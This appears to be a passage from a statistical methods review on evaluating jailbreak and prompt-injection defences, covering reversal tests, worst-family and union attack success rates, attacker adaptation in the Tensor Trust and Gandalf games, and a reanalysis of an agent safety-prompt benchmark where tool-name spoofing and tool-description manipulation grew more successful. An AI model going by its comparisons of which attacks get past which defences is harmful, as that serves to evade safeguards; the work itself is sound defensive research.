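A test for any interaction and the Gail–Simon test can give different results on the same data. In *Detecting Qualitative Interaction*, Bayman, Chaloner and Cowles reanalysed a trial that cooled patients during surgery for a ruptured brain aneurysm. Among men, 69% of the cooled patients had a good outcome, compared with 57% of those who were not cooled. Among women, the figures were 64% and 66%. The test for any interaction was significant (p = 0.03), but the Gail–Simon p-value was above 0.2 because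 the apparent harm to women was too small to distinguish from none.

Gail and Simon's example was a breast cancer trial with four groups of patients. The share still free of disease after three years differed between the two treatments by +16.3, −11.4, −4.7 and −15.1 percentage points, with standard errors of 7.9, 6.9, 6.1 and 5.5. Q is 11.4 on three degrees of freedom (p ≈ 0.01), so the effects differ. The positive group contributes 4.28 and the negative groups 10.94. G is the smaller of the two, 4.28, which is below the 5.43 needed for significance (p = 0.088). Boos and colleagues also report the results as relative hazards, which compare how quickly events occur. With those figures G is 6.5, and the reversal is significant. Because the result depends on the choice of outcome measure, it is a weak basis for treating the groups differently.

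The star-sign result in the ISIS-2 aspirin trial would also have failed the Gail–Simon test, whereas an ordinary interaction test could not have screened it out. Aspirin appeared to raise the odds of death by 9% in patients born under Gemini or Libra, with a standard error of 13%. The smaller sum is therefore (9/13)², or 0.48, well below the critical value of 2.71. Advocates of testing first can therefore answer this famous warning, at least when the concern is a false reversal rather than a false difference in size.

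### Harm that the test misses

This caution makes the Gail–Simon test more likely to miss real reversals. Boos and colleagues worked out an upper limit on its power in a trial large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting the average effect. Suppose a jailbreak defence lowers the ASR by 15 points in eight of ten equally sized families and raises it by 10 in the other two, for an average change of −10 points. In a trial sized to detect that average, the test has at most a 35% chance of finding the reversal. If only one of the ten families has a 10-point rise and the average is still −10, the limit is 22%.

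In one simulation with five subgroups, Boos and colleagues found that researchers would detect the average benefit 94% of the time and some kind of interaction 77% of the time, but a change of sign only 4% of the time. They worried that researchers who found an interaction would then run the Gail–Simon test, fail to find a change of sign, and wrongly conclude that the variation was unimportant.

More recent tests do somewhat better. *Multiple testing when many p-values are uniformly conservative* (2017) splits "no reversal" into two hypotheses, that no effect is negative and that none is positive, and concludes that there is a reversal only if both are rejected. *Simultaneous directional inference* (2023) reports a p-value of 0.040 from a newer test on the breast cancer data, where the Gail–Simon test gave 0.088. A tester who tries several such tests and reports only the significant one is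 again choosing the analysis after seeing the results, which a plan fixed in advance was supposed to prevent.

### Finding which families are hurt

A significant Gail–Simon result shows a reversal somewhere but doesn't identify the families involved. To find them, the tester has to test each simple effect, and with many families some will look significant by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% level by the number of tests. In 1979 Sture Holm published a version that detects more effects with the same protection against false positives.

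To apply Holm's method, the tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With m families, the tester compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. That result and all later ones count as unproven.

| Attack family | p-value | Threshold | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Role-play | 0.004 | 0.05/5 = 0.0100 | Effect established |
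| Encoding | 0.011 | 0.05/4 = 0.0125 | Effect established |
| Tool poisoning | 0.030 | 0.05/3 = 0.0167 | Stop |
| Multi-turn | 0.040 | – | Unproven |
| Direct override | 0.300 | – | Unproven |

Without a correction, four of the five would pass at 5%. Bonferroni would accept only role-play.

Relaxing the thresholds still keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%. Suppose the defence has no effect on m₀ of the m families. When the procedure first reaches one of these, it can have rejected at most m − m₀ hypotheses, so the threshold is no higher than 0.05/m₀. A false alarm therefore requires at least one of the m₀ p-values to fall below that level, and the chance of this is at most 5%. The argument doesn't need the tests to be independent, so it still holds when the families share requests.

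With ten families, the first threshold is 0.005, so an effect must be 2.81 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. Keeping an 80% chance of detection at that threshold takes about 70% more prompts. Grouping attacks into fewer families before the test starts reduces the number of extra prompts needed, but averaging within a family could hide a reversal.

### When the test finds nothing

Bayman and colleagues say the usual advice in medicine is to test for an interaction first and, if it isn't significant, to base the recommendation on the overall result. Godolphin and colleagues give much the same advice, but also warn against reading a non-significant result as proof of no effect. In another of their hypothetical examples, a drug cuts deaths by 27% in older patients and 29% in younger ones, but the second result isn't significant, only because there are fewer younger patients. Tests for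 interactions have so little power that researchers sometimes use a 10% significance threshold, which Godolphin and colleagues say they should agree on beforehand.

A test with 165 prompts per cell has a standard error of about 7 points for the interaction between two families. If the observed difference is 5 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −9 to +19, which is compatible with no interaction or a very large one. A tester who averages on the basis of this result hasn't shown that the effects are similar. Worse, a rule of averaging unless the interaction is significant rewards small tests, because a developer who runs fewer prompts is less likely to find a significant interaction.

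Large tests have the opposite problem. Boos and colleagues point out that, with enough data, even trivial variation becomes significant, and applying the rule strictly prevents testers from reporting an average that wouldn't mislead anyone. A defence that lowers one family by 10 points and another by 11 will fail the interaction test if the tester sends enough prompts.

To show that effects are similar, the tester has to choose a margin in advance, the smallest difference that would matter, and then show that the true difference is smaller. The usual method requires the whole 90% confidence interval to lie inside the margin. With a margin of 10 points and a standard error of 7, the interval extends 11.5 points on either side of the estimate, so even an observed difference of zero would not show that the effects are similar.

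Boos and colleagues propose judging an interaction by its "interaction magnitude", which is the standard deviation of the true simple effects divided by the absolute value of their mean. If the effects follow a normal distribution, a magnitude of 0.5 implies that about 2% of subgroups have an effect in the wrong direction, and a magnitude of 1 implies about 16%. Boos and colleagues suggest 0.5 as a possible cut-off. Simple effects of −7.5 and −12.5 points give a magnitude of 0.35, while −5 and −15 give 0.71. Testers have only estimates of the effects, so the calculation must subtract the variation due to noise and include a confidence interval.

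This measure also detects a pattern that the Gail–Simon test is not designed to detect. Suppose a defence has no effect against five families and an effect of −20 points against the other five. It makes no family worse, and its average effect is a favourable −10 points. But its interaction magnitude is just over 1, and a developer whose users mostly face the first five families would gain little from using it.

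## The case for reporting the worst attack family

Averages and interaction tests both assume a fixed mix of attacks, but attackers choose the mix. Someone who finds that encoded requests get past a filter has no reason to keep using role-play. An average over attack families may therefore match no attacker's actual success rate, because attackers who know what works will succeed more often than the average and those who don't will succeed less often. People who hold this view think testers should report how the system does against the attack family that works best on it.

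Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested Claude Opus 4.8 against four families of automated attack. Franco counted a response as a success only if at least four of five judge models rated it harmful.

| Attack family | Successes | ASR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tree search (explores many rewordings and drops the weak ones) | 667 of 7,826 | 8.52% |
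| Iterative rewriting | 333 of 4,346 | 7.66% |
| One-shot persuasion | 235 of 7,826 | 3.00% |
| Fixed obfuscation templates | 80 of 46,956 | 0.17% |

The ASR is 2.0% when all attempts are pooled, 4.8% when the four families are weighted equally, and 8.5% for the worst family. The pooled figure is low because 70% of the attempts used obfuscation templates, which worked about once in 590 tries, so a real attacker would soon give up on them.

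### Worst-family ASR and union ASR

The worst-family ASR is the highest success rate among the tested families, or max_k ASR_k. It is also the highest average that any mix of those families can produce, because moving weight to the most successful family never lowers the average. Using this measure means assuming that the attacker knows or can discover which family works best overall, uses it for every request, and gets as many tries as the tester did.

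The union ASR is the share of harmful requests that at least one tested attack gets through. It applies to a stronger attacker, who either knows which attack suits each request or can try them all and recognise a success. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) used it to simulate an "adaptive" attacker, who succeeded on a request if any of 28 attacks did. This attacker succeeded on every request in the paper's main comparison.

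A tester can't calculate the union from the family rates alone. Suppose role-play succeeds on 40% of requests and encoding succeeds on 20% of the same requests. The union is 40% if role-play succeeds on every request that encoding does, and 60% if they never succeed on the same request. If the successes are independent, it is 1 − 0.6 × 0.8, or 52%.

The union, meaning the share of requests on which at least one attack family succeeds, can rise even when every family's attack success rate (ASR) falls. Suppose there are two families, and without a defence both succeed on the same 30 requests out of 100. With the defence on, each succeeds on 20 requests, with no overlap. The average ASR and the worst-family ASR both fall from 30% to 20%, but the union rises from 30% to 40%.

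The union also grows with the number of tries, even if the attacks are identical, because an unlikely success becomes probable over enough repeats. Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, 50 times each to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model, with its randomness setting turned up. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 31% for the same model with one try per request. The best of that study's 17 jailbreak methods, which also had about 50 tries, reached 88%, and many of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable. Still, a union over 28 attacks means little unless we know the success rate of 28 plain repeats.

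Which family is worst can also depend on the number of tries. Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks by changing the number and arrangement of attempts. They recommend giving every attack the same number of responses and reporting how failures accumulate over repeated tries. In Franco's test, one attempt at iterative rewriting could run for 12 rounds in 8 parallel streams, while the obfuscation templates made a fixed change to the request without using feedback. Some of the gap between those two families may therefore come from the difference in effort.

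### Reversals and the worst case

A sign-reversing interaction can make the worst case better or worse. Each row below gives the success rates of two attack families, in percent, and the average weights them equally.

| Defence off | Defence on | Simple effects | Average ASR | Worst-family ASR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60, 10 | 20, 20 | −40, +10 | 35 → 20 | 60 → 20 |
| 30, 30 | 5, 40 | −25, +10 | 30 → 22.5 | 30 → 40 |
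| 30, 30 | 35, 40 | +5, +10 | 30 → 37.5 | 30 → 40 |

In the first row, the defence doubles the success rate of one attack family but lowers that of the best available attack from 60% to 20%. A developer who rejected every defence that made any attack family more successful would leave the 60% success rate in place to avoid a 10-point rise in another family. In the second row, the average improves by 7.5 points, but an attacker who picks the better attack succeeds a third more often than before.

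The worst case can worsen without a reversal, as in the third row, where the defence hurts both families. But the average ASR also rises in that case, so the failure is visible in the average. If the average falls under a fixed mix while the worst-family ASR rises, there must be a reversal. Some family's rate must have fallen to lower the average, and the new worst family's rate must have risen, because no family had a rate that high before.

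The defence that lowers the ASR for role-play from 40% to 20% and raises it for encoding from 20% to 40% leaves the worst-family ASR at 40%. An attacker who can switch from role-play to encoding still succeeds 40% of the time, while one who knows only role-play succeeds half as often as before.

### Problems with reporting a maximum

The highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Suppose ten attack families each have a true success rate of 30%, and the tester sends 33 prompts from each. Each measured rate has a standard error of 8 percentage points, and the highest of ten such estimates is on average about 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so the tester would typically report a worst-family ASR of about 42%, which is 12 points too high. With 1,000 prompts per family, the excess would be about 2 points.

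This bias doesn't necessarily cancel when the tester compares results with and without the defence. Suppose that without the defence one family succeeds 60% of the time and the other nine 30%, and that the defence brings all ten to 30%. Without the defence, one family is clearly the worst, so the measured maximum is close to the true 60%. With the defence, all ten families are equal and the measured maximum is about 42%. The tester would measure an improvement of about 18 points when the true one is 30. Picking the worst family using half the prompts and estimating its success rate from the other half removes the upward bias, but the estimate is less precise and the tester may pick the wrong family.

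The maximum also depends on which attacks the tester tried. Adding an attack family can raise it but never lower it, so a developer can get a better score by testing fewer families. Franco ran only two of the four families against the newer Claude Fable 5.1, having abandoned iterative rewriting because of its cost, so the model's worst-family ASR of 8.75% is a lower bound. Dividing the results more finely also raises the maximum. Against Opus 4.8, tree search succeeded 8.5% of the time overall but 18.6% of the time on requests about child safety.

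Worst-family ASR leaves out the results of every attack family except the most successful one. By this measure, Opus 4.8 (8.52%) and Fable 5.1 (8.75%) are about equally robust. But one-shot persuasion, which needs no search or feedback, succeeded 3.00% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1. Some of that difference may be due to the newer attacking model that Franco used against Fable 5.1. Even so, a developer would want to know that the easiest attack succeeded nearly as often on Fable 5.1 as the most elaborate one.

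The worst-family ASR also doesn't measure how much harm each success does. If one family succeeds 40% of the time and another only 10%, but the second does ten times as much damage per success, then the second does 2.5 times as much expected damage per attempt. A developer relying on the worst-family ASR would still focus on the first.

### Weighting attacks by expected threat

A compromise is to weight each family by how often attackers are likely to use it and how much damage a success would do:

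expected harm = Σ n_k × ASR_k × h_k

Here n_k is the expected number of attempts from family k, and h_k is the average damage per success. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) suggests weighting attacks by severity and likelihood of use, although its own analysis treats all successes as equally severe.

This looks like the weighted average that a supporter of the main effect would calculate. The difference is that n_k can change when the developer turns the defence on. Leaving damage aside, one simple way to allow for this is to suppose that a fraction f of attackers move to whichever family works best and the rest stick to the original mix:

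expected ASR = f × worst-family ASR + (1 − f) × average ASR

With f = 0 this is the average, and with f = 1 it is the worst-family ASR. For the defence that takes two equally common families from (30, 30) to (5, 40), the change is 10f − 7.5(1 − f), or 17.5f − 7.5 points, so the defence is worth having only if fewer than about 43% of attackers use whichever family works best. The defence that takes the rates from (60, 10) to (20, 20) is an improvement at any f, and a developer could adopt it without knowing how attackers behave.

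### Do attackers follow what works?

The best evidence comes from games, in which researchers can see every attempt. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied Tensor Trust, an online game in which players write instructions for a language model that guards a virtual bank account and try to break into other players' accounts. Players could read every attack on their own account and see whether it had worked. The data cover 563,349 attacks from June 2023 to February 2024.

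For each attack that a player received, Chen and colleagues chose up to five control texts. These were attacks that other people had sent to comparable players in the previous 24 hours but that never reached this player. They then checked which texts the player used against somebody else within a week.

| Text | Reused within a week |
| --- | --- |
| Received, and it succeeded | 10.0% |
| Received, and it leaked the access code | 7.4% |
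| Received, and it nearly succeeded | 1.0% |
| Received, and it failed | 0.72% |
| Control text, never received | 0.03% |

In a near-miss, the model's reply began with the winning words "access granted" but continued, so the game scored it as a failure. Most of these replies looked like successes to a research assistant who didn't know what the study was about. Players still reused near-misses about as rarely as outright failures, which suggests that they cared about whether an attack had succeeded in the game. When Chen and colleagues compared the same text across players and held the defence and sender fixed, success raised the chance of reuse by 7.3 percentage points over failure.

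Receiving a successful attack barely affected whether a player attacked anyone in the following week, but it changed which text they used. The worst-case argument relies on this kind of switching. The effect was largest among the busiest attackers. Success raised reuse of the text by 17.4 points among players who had made at least 50 attacks in the previous week, compared with 0.4 points among those who had made none.

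But the players often didn't choose the best attack. About three quarters of attacks used a text that the attacker was the first to submit, and these succeeded 4.1% of the time. Only 8.9% of attacks used a text that the attacker had received before first using it, and these succeeded 16.4% of the time. These figures are hard to reconcile with f = 0 or f = 1, though the study doesn't estimate f.

Defenders also adapted. After a player changed a breached defence, near-copies of the successful attack became 24.5 points less successful against that player, relative to other defenders. An attacker who wants to use the best attack therefore has to keep checking which one it is.

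The study used data from a game played for virtual money against 2023 models, and the attacks that players received were not randomly assigned. It also tracked the reuse of particular texts, so it doesn't show how readily attackers will learn to use encodings when their role-play attacks stop working.

The Gandalf game provides evidence on how people choose between kinds of attack. Players try to talk a chatbot into revealing a password, and each level has a different defence. In late 2024, Pfister and colleagues collected 279,675 prompts from a version that randomly assigned the model, the chatbot's task and the order of three of the defences. Players chose their own attacks, and could suit them to the defence because each level's description hinted at it.

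The raw success rate of each kind of attack is misleading when players use different attacks on different levels. Suppose any attack works 80% of the time on an easy level and 20% on a hard one. If players make 90% of their persuasion attempts on the easy level and 90% of their obfuscation attempts on the hard one, persuasion appears to succeed 74% of the time and obfuscation 26%, although the two are equally good on each level. A tester who used these figures to find the worst attack family would pick persuasion only because players used it mostly against weak defences.

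Pfister and colleagues therefore estimated an interventional success rate, which is how often an attack of kind a would succeed in chatbot task s if attackers had to use it whatever defence they faced:

interventional ASR(a, s) = Σ_d P(d | s) × P(success | a, d, s)

Here d is a combination of defence and model. The formula calculates the attack's success rate against each combination, then averages these rates using the same weights for every kind of attack. In the example above, with the two levels equally common, it gives 50% for both kinds of attack.

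Telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions had an interventional success rate of about 0.5 when the chatbot's task was to summarise text, but only about 0.2 when it was a general assistant. Against the general assistant, asking for partial information or asking indirectly for the password was among the most successful approaches. The worst family for one application may therefore be a poor guide to the worst for another. These estimates assume that nothing outside the model, defence and task affects both the choice of attack and its success. Players' skill might well affect both, if better players prefer certain attacks. The analysis also uses only each player's last prompt on each level.

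The Gandalf players were also persistent. Against a general assistant with no defence, those who succeeded needed about 1.4 prompts on average. When the assistant had long, detailed instructions to protect the password, they needed between 28 and 35, depending on the model. Pfister and colleagues measure security by the share of attackers who never get through, and each attacker decides which attacks to use and when to stop. That share was 93% for GPT-4 with the detailed instructions. This measure requires no assumption about f, because the data already reflect the attackers' choices, but it requires many willing attackers.

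### Reporting the whole distribution

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, object to summarising even a single attack by its best result. Most attacks have settings that the attacker can adjust, and researchers often publish the ASR for only one or a few of them. The paper proposes that they list every setting tested and report the success rate of each, along with the best, the mean and the union. It adds a Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM):

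VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

This is zero when every setting works equally well and close to 1 when only one of many works. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal tested two attacks on the same 100 harmful requests. Some of their results were:

| Attack and target model | Settings | Mean ASR | Best ASR | Union ASR | VSM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iterative rewriting, Mistral-7B | 9 | 39.7% | 69% | 88% | 0.43 |
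| Encoding, Mistral-7B | 36 | 15.9% | 81% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Encoding, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 2.7% | 17% | 43% | 0.84 |

A developer who read only that the encoding attack's best setting succeeded 17% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B would not know that 43% of the requests got through under at least one setting. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal accept that the best result is a meaningful measure of what an attacker can do and would keep it, but they object that it can't show that different settings succeed on different requests. They add that the extra reporting takes little work, because researchers have usually run several settings already to find the best one.

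Some of the gap between the best setting and the union may come from having more tries. The study didn't compare 36 different settings with 36 repeats of the best one, so its results can't show how much of the gap is due to extra tries and how much to differences between the settings.

Another weakness of the VSM is that it depends on how many useless settings the researcher includes. The encoding test on Mistral-7B used a six-by-six grid, and just over two thirds of the successes were in one row. If the researchers had tested only that row, the mean would have been 65.7% and the VSM would have been 0.19 instead of 0.80, with the same best result. A high VSM also does not show whether a model is safe. If a defence blocked nine of ten equally successful settings and left the tenth untouched, the VSM would rise from 0 to 0.9, but an attacker who knew the tenth setting would do as well as before.

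Maple, Kumar and Tapwal studied variants of single attacks on models with no added defence. A tester could apply the same idea across attack families by publishing the outcome of every attack on every request, with and without the defence. Readers could then calculate the union and the worst-family ASR, or an average weighted by the threats they expect.

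## Whether defences help against some attack families and hurt against others

A safety prompt for AI agents is the clearest published case of a defence that seems to help against some attacks and hurt against others. *MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested the prompt on agents that use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The prompt barely changed the overall attack success rate (ASR), but some attack types became much less successful and a few became more successful.

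### A safety prompt for tool-using agents

The benchmark has 245 tasks in financial analysis, map navigation, code repositories, web search and browser automation. Each task contains exactly one attack, drawn from 20 types. The attack can be in the user's message, in the tools that an outside server offers, or in the messages between the agent and its tools. After each run, a program checks the log for signs that the attack worked, so the scores don't depend on a model's grading of the answer.

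Thirteen models attempted the tasks with and without the safety prompt. The prompt tells the agent to refuse malicious requests, to stop before it touches credentials or system files, to watch for suspicious tool calls, and to err on the side of caution. With the prompt, the overall attack success rate (ASR) fell from 39.88% to 38.65%, a difference that is not statistically significant (p = 0.29).

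Zong and colleagues publish each model's success rates without the prompt, by attack type. Within each type, the rates differ by multiples of a fixed step (10 points for code execution, 1/23 for function overlapping), so a reader can infer how many tasks the type has. The inferred counts fit the published totals for each group of attacks. The following table combines these counts with the reported changes.

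| Attack type | Tasks | ASR, prompt off | ASR, prompt on | Simple effect | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious code execution | 10 | 26.2% | 4.6% | −21.5 | 0.0016 |
| Credential theft | 9 | 41.9% | 20.5% | −21.4 | 0.0027 |
| Remote access control | 10 | 13.1% | 2.3% | −10.8 | 0.0093 |
| Preference manipulation | 22 | 47.6% | 54.9% | +7.3 | below 0.05 |
| Function overlapping | 23 | 50.2% | 59.5% | +9.4 | below 0.05 |
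| Excessive privileges misuse | 1 | 61.5% | 84.6% | +23.1 | 0.082 |
| The other 14 types | 170 | 39.6% | 38.6% | −1.1 | – |

In function overlapping, a hostile server registers a tool with almost the same name as a trusted one. In preference manipulation, a tool's description includes praise meant to make the agent choose that tool. Privilege misuse means using a powerful tool for a job that doesn't need one.

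Across all models and tasks, there were 67 fewer successes among the three types that the prompt helped against and 52 more among the three where the ASR rose. The other 14 types had 24 fewer, for a net fall of 39 successes out of 3,185 attempts. The near-zero average therefore comes from sizeable changes that mostly cancel out.

The average also depends on the benchmark's mix of attack types. Across the three types where attack success fell and the two where it rose significantly, the average change is −1.9 points if types are weighted by their number of tasks, as in the benchmark. It is −7.4 points if they are weighted equally, because the types that the prompt helped against have fewer than half as many tasks as the others. If attackers used only code execution and function overlapping, the prompt would reduce the number of successful attacks as long as more than about 30% of attacks were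 code execution.

### How firm the rises are

The 23-point rise for privilege misuse is the largest in the table but the least informative, because it appears to rest on a single task. Three models handled that task safely without the prompt and failed it with the prompt, while the other ten didn't change. A summary by worst attack family would have the same problem, because identity spoofing, which succeeded against all thirteen models without the prompt, also appears to have only one task.

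There is more data on function overlapping and preference manipulation. The rises are about two extra successful attacks per model out of 23 for function overlapping, and one or two out of 22 for preference manipulation.

The effect size of 0.31 standard deviations and p-value of 0.29 reported for the overall change match a paired t-test across the thirteen models, since 0.31 × √13 is about 1.1 standard errors. If Zong and colleagues tested each attack type in the same way, a small p-value shows that the models responded consistently to the benchmark's tasks, but not that ten other code-execution tasks would give the same result. The thirteen models also aren't independent draws, since four came from OpenAI and two each from Anthropic and Google.

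With 20 attack types tested, Holm's correction requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.0025. Code execution meets that threshold, but credential theft narrowly misses the next one, 0.0026. Credential theft and all the results with larger p-values, including both rises, therefore count as unproven. This makes the evidence that the prompt does harm weaker than the evidence that it helps.

The pattern is similar when counting models. Eleven models had at least one successful code-execution attack without the prompt, and all eleven improved with it. Eight had at least one successful remote-access attack without the prompt, and all eight improved. For function overlapping, nine models got worse and two got better. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6.5% of the time.

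Zong and colleagues tested each attack type separately and report no test for an interaction, but the published figures are enough for a rough one. If the per-type tests were paired t-tests, the p-values imply a standard error of about 5.3 points for code execution and at most 4.3 for function overlapping. The two effects are 30.9 points apart. Whatever their correlation across models, the standard error of that gap is at most 5.3 + 4.3 = 9.6 points, so the gap is at least 3.2 standard errors. If the effects are uncorrelated, the gap is at least 4.5 standard errors.

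This comparison looks stronger than it is because the two attack types were chosen for their extreme results. Still, it would be surprising if the prompt had the same effect on both. The evidence is stronger for an interaction than for a reversal, which is plausible but unproven.

### The results by model

The attack success rate fell for seven models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and o4-mini, both of Google's Gemini 2.5 models, and xAI's Grok-4. It rose for six models, which were the two Claude models and all four open-weight models (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3-235B and GLM-4.5).

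Zong and colleagues report six rises in ASR, but one of them is almost certainly not real. They give Claude 3.7 Sonnet an increase of 0.01 points, but changing the outcome of one of the 245 tasks moves a model's ASR by 0.41 points. The figure is presumably a rounding error, which would leave seven models improved, five worse and one unchanged.

o4-mini improved the most, by 8.98 points, or 22 tasks. That is more than half of the net drop of 39 successful attacks across all thirteen models, and without o4-mini the average change would be about −0.6 points instead of −1.2. Some of its improvement may be regression to the mean, since o4-mini also had the highest ASR without the prompt (48.16%) and an unusually bad first result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. Grok-4 improved by only 2.86 points overall, but it improved on 60% of the attack types, more than any other model.

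Six of the thirteen models had reported rises, the largest being 5.30 points for Kimi-K2. All four open-weight models were among those six, which would happen about 2% of the time if the direction of the change were unrelated to whether a model is open-weight or proprietary. This suggests a link, but nobody appears to have predicted it, and thirteen models can be divided in many other ways.

Newer models have superseded all thirteen. GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model in the test, dates from August 2025, and later models may respond quite differently to the same prompt.

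### Why the prompt might backfire

The prompt's instructions are a fairly good match for the attack types it helped against. They include refusing malicious requests from the user, and all three of those types put the harmful request in the user's message. They also mention credentials, system files and code with unclear purposes. They don't cover how to choose between two tools with similar names, or between a plain description and a boastful one.

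That would explain why the prompt fails to help against function overlapping and preference manipulation, but not why these attacks became more successful. An agent told to be careful may be more likely to choose a tool that describes itself as reliable, or a long safety prompt may make the agent pay less attention to small differences between tool names. The experiment tests neither hypothesis, and the increase could also be due to chance. Running the same tasks with a neutral prompt of equal length would help show whether length alone has this effect.

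### Blocking a response and changing it

Some defences can't have this problem. Consider a filter that either lets a prompt and its answer through untouched or blocks them. For a fixed prompt sent to a fixed model, let H be the event that the model's answer is (or would have been) harmful, and B the event that the filter blocks it. Then:

ASR(off) = P(H)

ASR(on) = P(H and not B)

simple effect = −P(H and B)

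The filter can't make any attack family more successful, because its simple effect is to lower the success rate by the chance that it catches a harmful answer. The interaction can still be very large, since the filter may catch nearly every role-play attack and no encoded ones.

A safety prompt, a rewritten input and extra training all change what the model writes, so they have no such guarantee. For the same set of prompts, their simple effect has two parts:

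simple effect = share that turn harmful − share that turn safe

Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, compared outputs for the same prompts with and without each of nine defences, on eleven models and 20 attacks. They found that a defence can turn a previously safe output harmful, which they call backfire. Backfire doesn't require a rise in any family's ASR. If a defence makes 12% of the prompts in a family safe and 2% harmful, the family's ASR falls by 10 points and the 2% disappear from view. (If the model answers with some randomness, a few prompts will also switch in each direction with no defence at all. Running the undefended model twice shows how many.)

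The guarantee for filters assumes that the prompts stay the same, which is false when an automated attack uses each refusal to write its next attempt. The guarantee is also doubtful for agents, because an agent may respond to a blocked tool call by trying another approach. The block has then become part of the agent's input, so the filter is changing the agent's behaviour.

A filter that is itself a language model can also produce harmful content. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models, which are meant to label prompts safe or unsafe. Two of them sometimes wrote harmful content instead of a label. That text doesn't reach the user if the surrounding system reads only the label, but if the system passes on the guard's output, the attack succeeds because of the filter.

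### Filters as a check on noise

A simple filter can't truly raise the ASR on a fixed prompt, so any rise measured for one indicates how large a spurious rise can be. Luo and Han tested both kinds of defence on the same attacks, so their results allow this check. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of harmful requests that succeed in one run of an attack. A run includes several tries, up to 20 for the attack in which another language model rewrites the request. Each cell gives the change for Vicuna, then for GPT-3.5.

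| Defence | What it does | Optimised suffixes | Requests rewritten by a model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity filter | Blocks unnatural text | −78.7, −86.0 | +4.3, +4.5 |
| Prompt classifier | Blocks suspected attacks | −43.0, −28.7 | +3.3, +3.3 |
| Self-reminder | Adds a safety instruction | −44.3, −85.3 | +0.5, −5.5 |
| In-context examples | Adds examples of refusals | −41.7, −87.3 | +3.3, +3.0 |
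| Defensive suffix | Adds an optimised safety text | −8.0, −22.0 | +8.5, +7.0 |

The last row is weaker evidence of a reversal on both models than it looks on its own, because the two filters also show rises of 3 to 5 points against rewritten requests in all four cases. The attacking model presumably wrote new versions for each test, so the prompts weren't fixed. Every defence is also compared with the same undefended run, so if that run happened to come out low, all the defences would look worse than they are.

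It is fairer to compare the defensive suffix with the perplexity filter. The filter can't raise the true ASR above the undefended model's on the same prompts, so this comparison should, if anything, exaggerate the suffix's harm. The increases in ASR with the suffix shrink to 4.3 points on Vicuna and 2.5 on GPT-3.5. Each has a standard error of about 3.3 points if the 400 runs in each condition are independent, so neither is distinguishable from zero.

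The suffix's measured effect also depends on how success is counted. When Luo and Han count a request as a success if any of 80 tries works, the suffix raises the attack success rate for rewritten requests from 91% to 95% on Vicuna and leaves it at 95% on GPT-3.5.

Results can vary between tests for reasons other than sampling noise. One pair of input guards reduced the attack success rate for one attack to 0% on both models. When Luo and Han added two output guards to the same pair, the rate was 3% on both. Adding guards can't let through attacks that the original pair blocks, so something else must have differed between the tests. A single comparison therefore isn't enough to establish a rise of a few points in one attack family.

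### Differences in size

Differences across attacks in the size of a defence's effect are much easier to find than differences in sign. The perplexity filter nearly eliminates optimised suffixes, which look like gibberish, but does essentially nothing against the other four attacks Luo and Han used. Its average reduction of 19.2% comes almost entirely from that one attack, so it is a poor estimate of the filter's effect on any of the five.

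In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of pattern across 59 models with up to 5 billion parameters. They tested five defences on 70 harmful questions.

- A perplexity filter cut the success of one kind of optimised suffix to nearly zero but left fluent attacks, such as persuasion, almost unchanged.
- A small guard model roughly halved the ASR for most attacks, but lowered it by only 2% for one that combines an elaborate template with an optimised suffix.
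- Retokenisation, which splits the prompt's words in unusual places, brought the average ASR down to about 20% for most attacks. One model then read "identity theft" as "identify the ft" and gave a harmless, irrelevant answer.
- Adversarial training, tested on three of the weaker models, reduced the average ASR from 58% to 10%. It eliminated the attack used in training and nearly eliminated similar ones, but barely affected an attack that builds up over several turns.

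The remaining defence, a reminder to behave responsibly, produced the only reported rise in ASR. It reduced the ASR of the more robust models to between 54% and 86% of its original level. It had little effect on the weaker models, and the ASR rose slightly for the MobileLLaMA family. Wang and colleagues suggest that a reminder's effect is limited by the safety awareness a model already has. This may also apply to the open-weight models in the MCP test, although those models are far larger and the idea hasn't been tested on them. It explains why a reminder might not help better than it explains why one might do harm.

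A defence's effect can also differ between familiar and unfamiliar attacks. The best guard model in Young's test classified 91.0% of prompts from public collections correctly, but only 33.8% of prompts that were new to it. Young suspects that some guards had seen the public prompts in training. If so, a test built from public attacks overstates how much a filter will help against new ones. One guard's accuracy fell only 6.5 points on the new prompts, but it was one of the two guards that sometimes produced harmful content.

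In the broadest test, defences lowered the ASR almost everywhere. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used their PandaGuard framework to run 19 attacks against 49 models, with and without nine defences. Every defence lowered the average ASR, and for individual models the defences together typically lowered it by a third to a half. The ASR also fell in every category of harm.

These averages over many attacks and models rule out a defence that raises the ASR across all of them, but the ASR could still have risen for one of the 171 combinations of attack and defence. Shen and colleagues also counted a response as a success only if the judge gave it the maximum score of 10, so a defence that turned refusals into partly harmful answers would not have raised the ASR.

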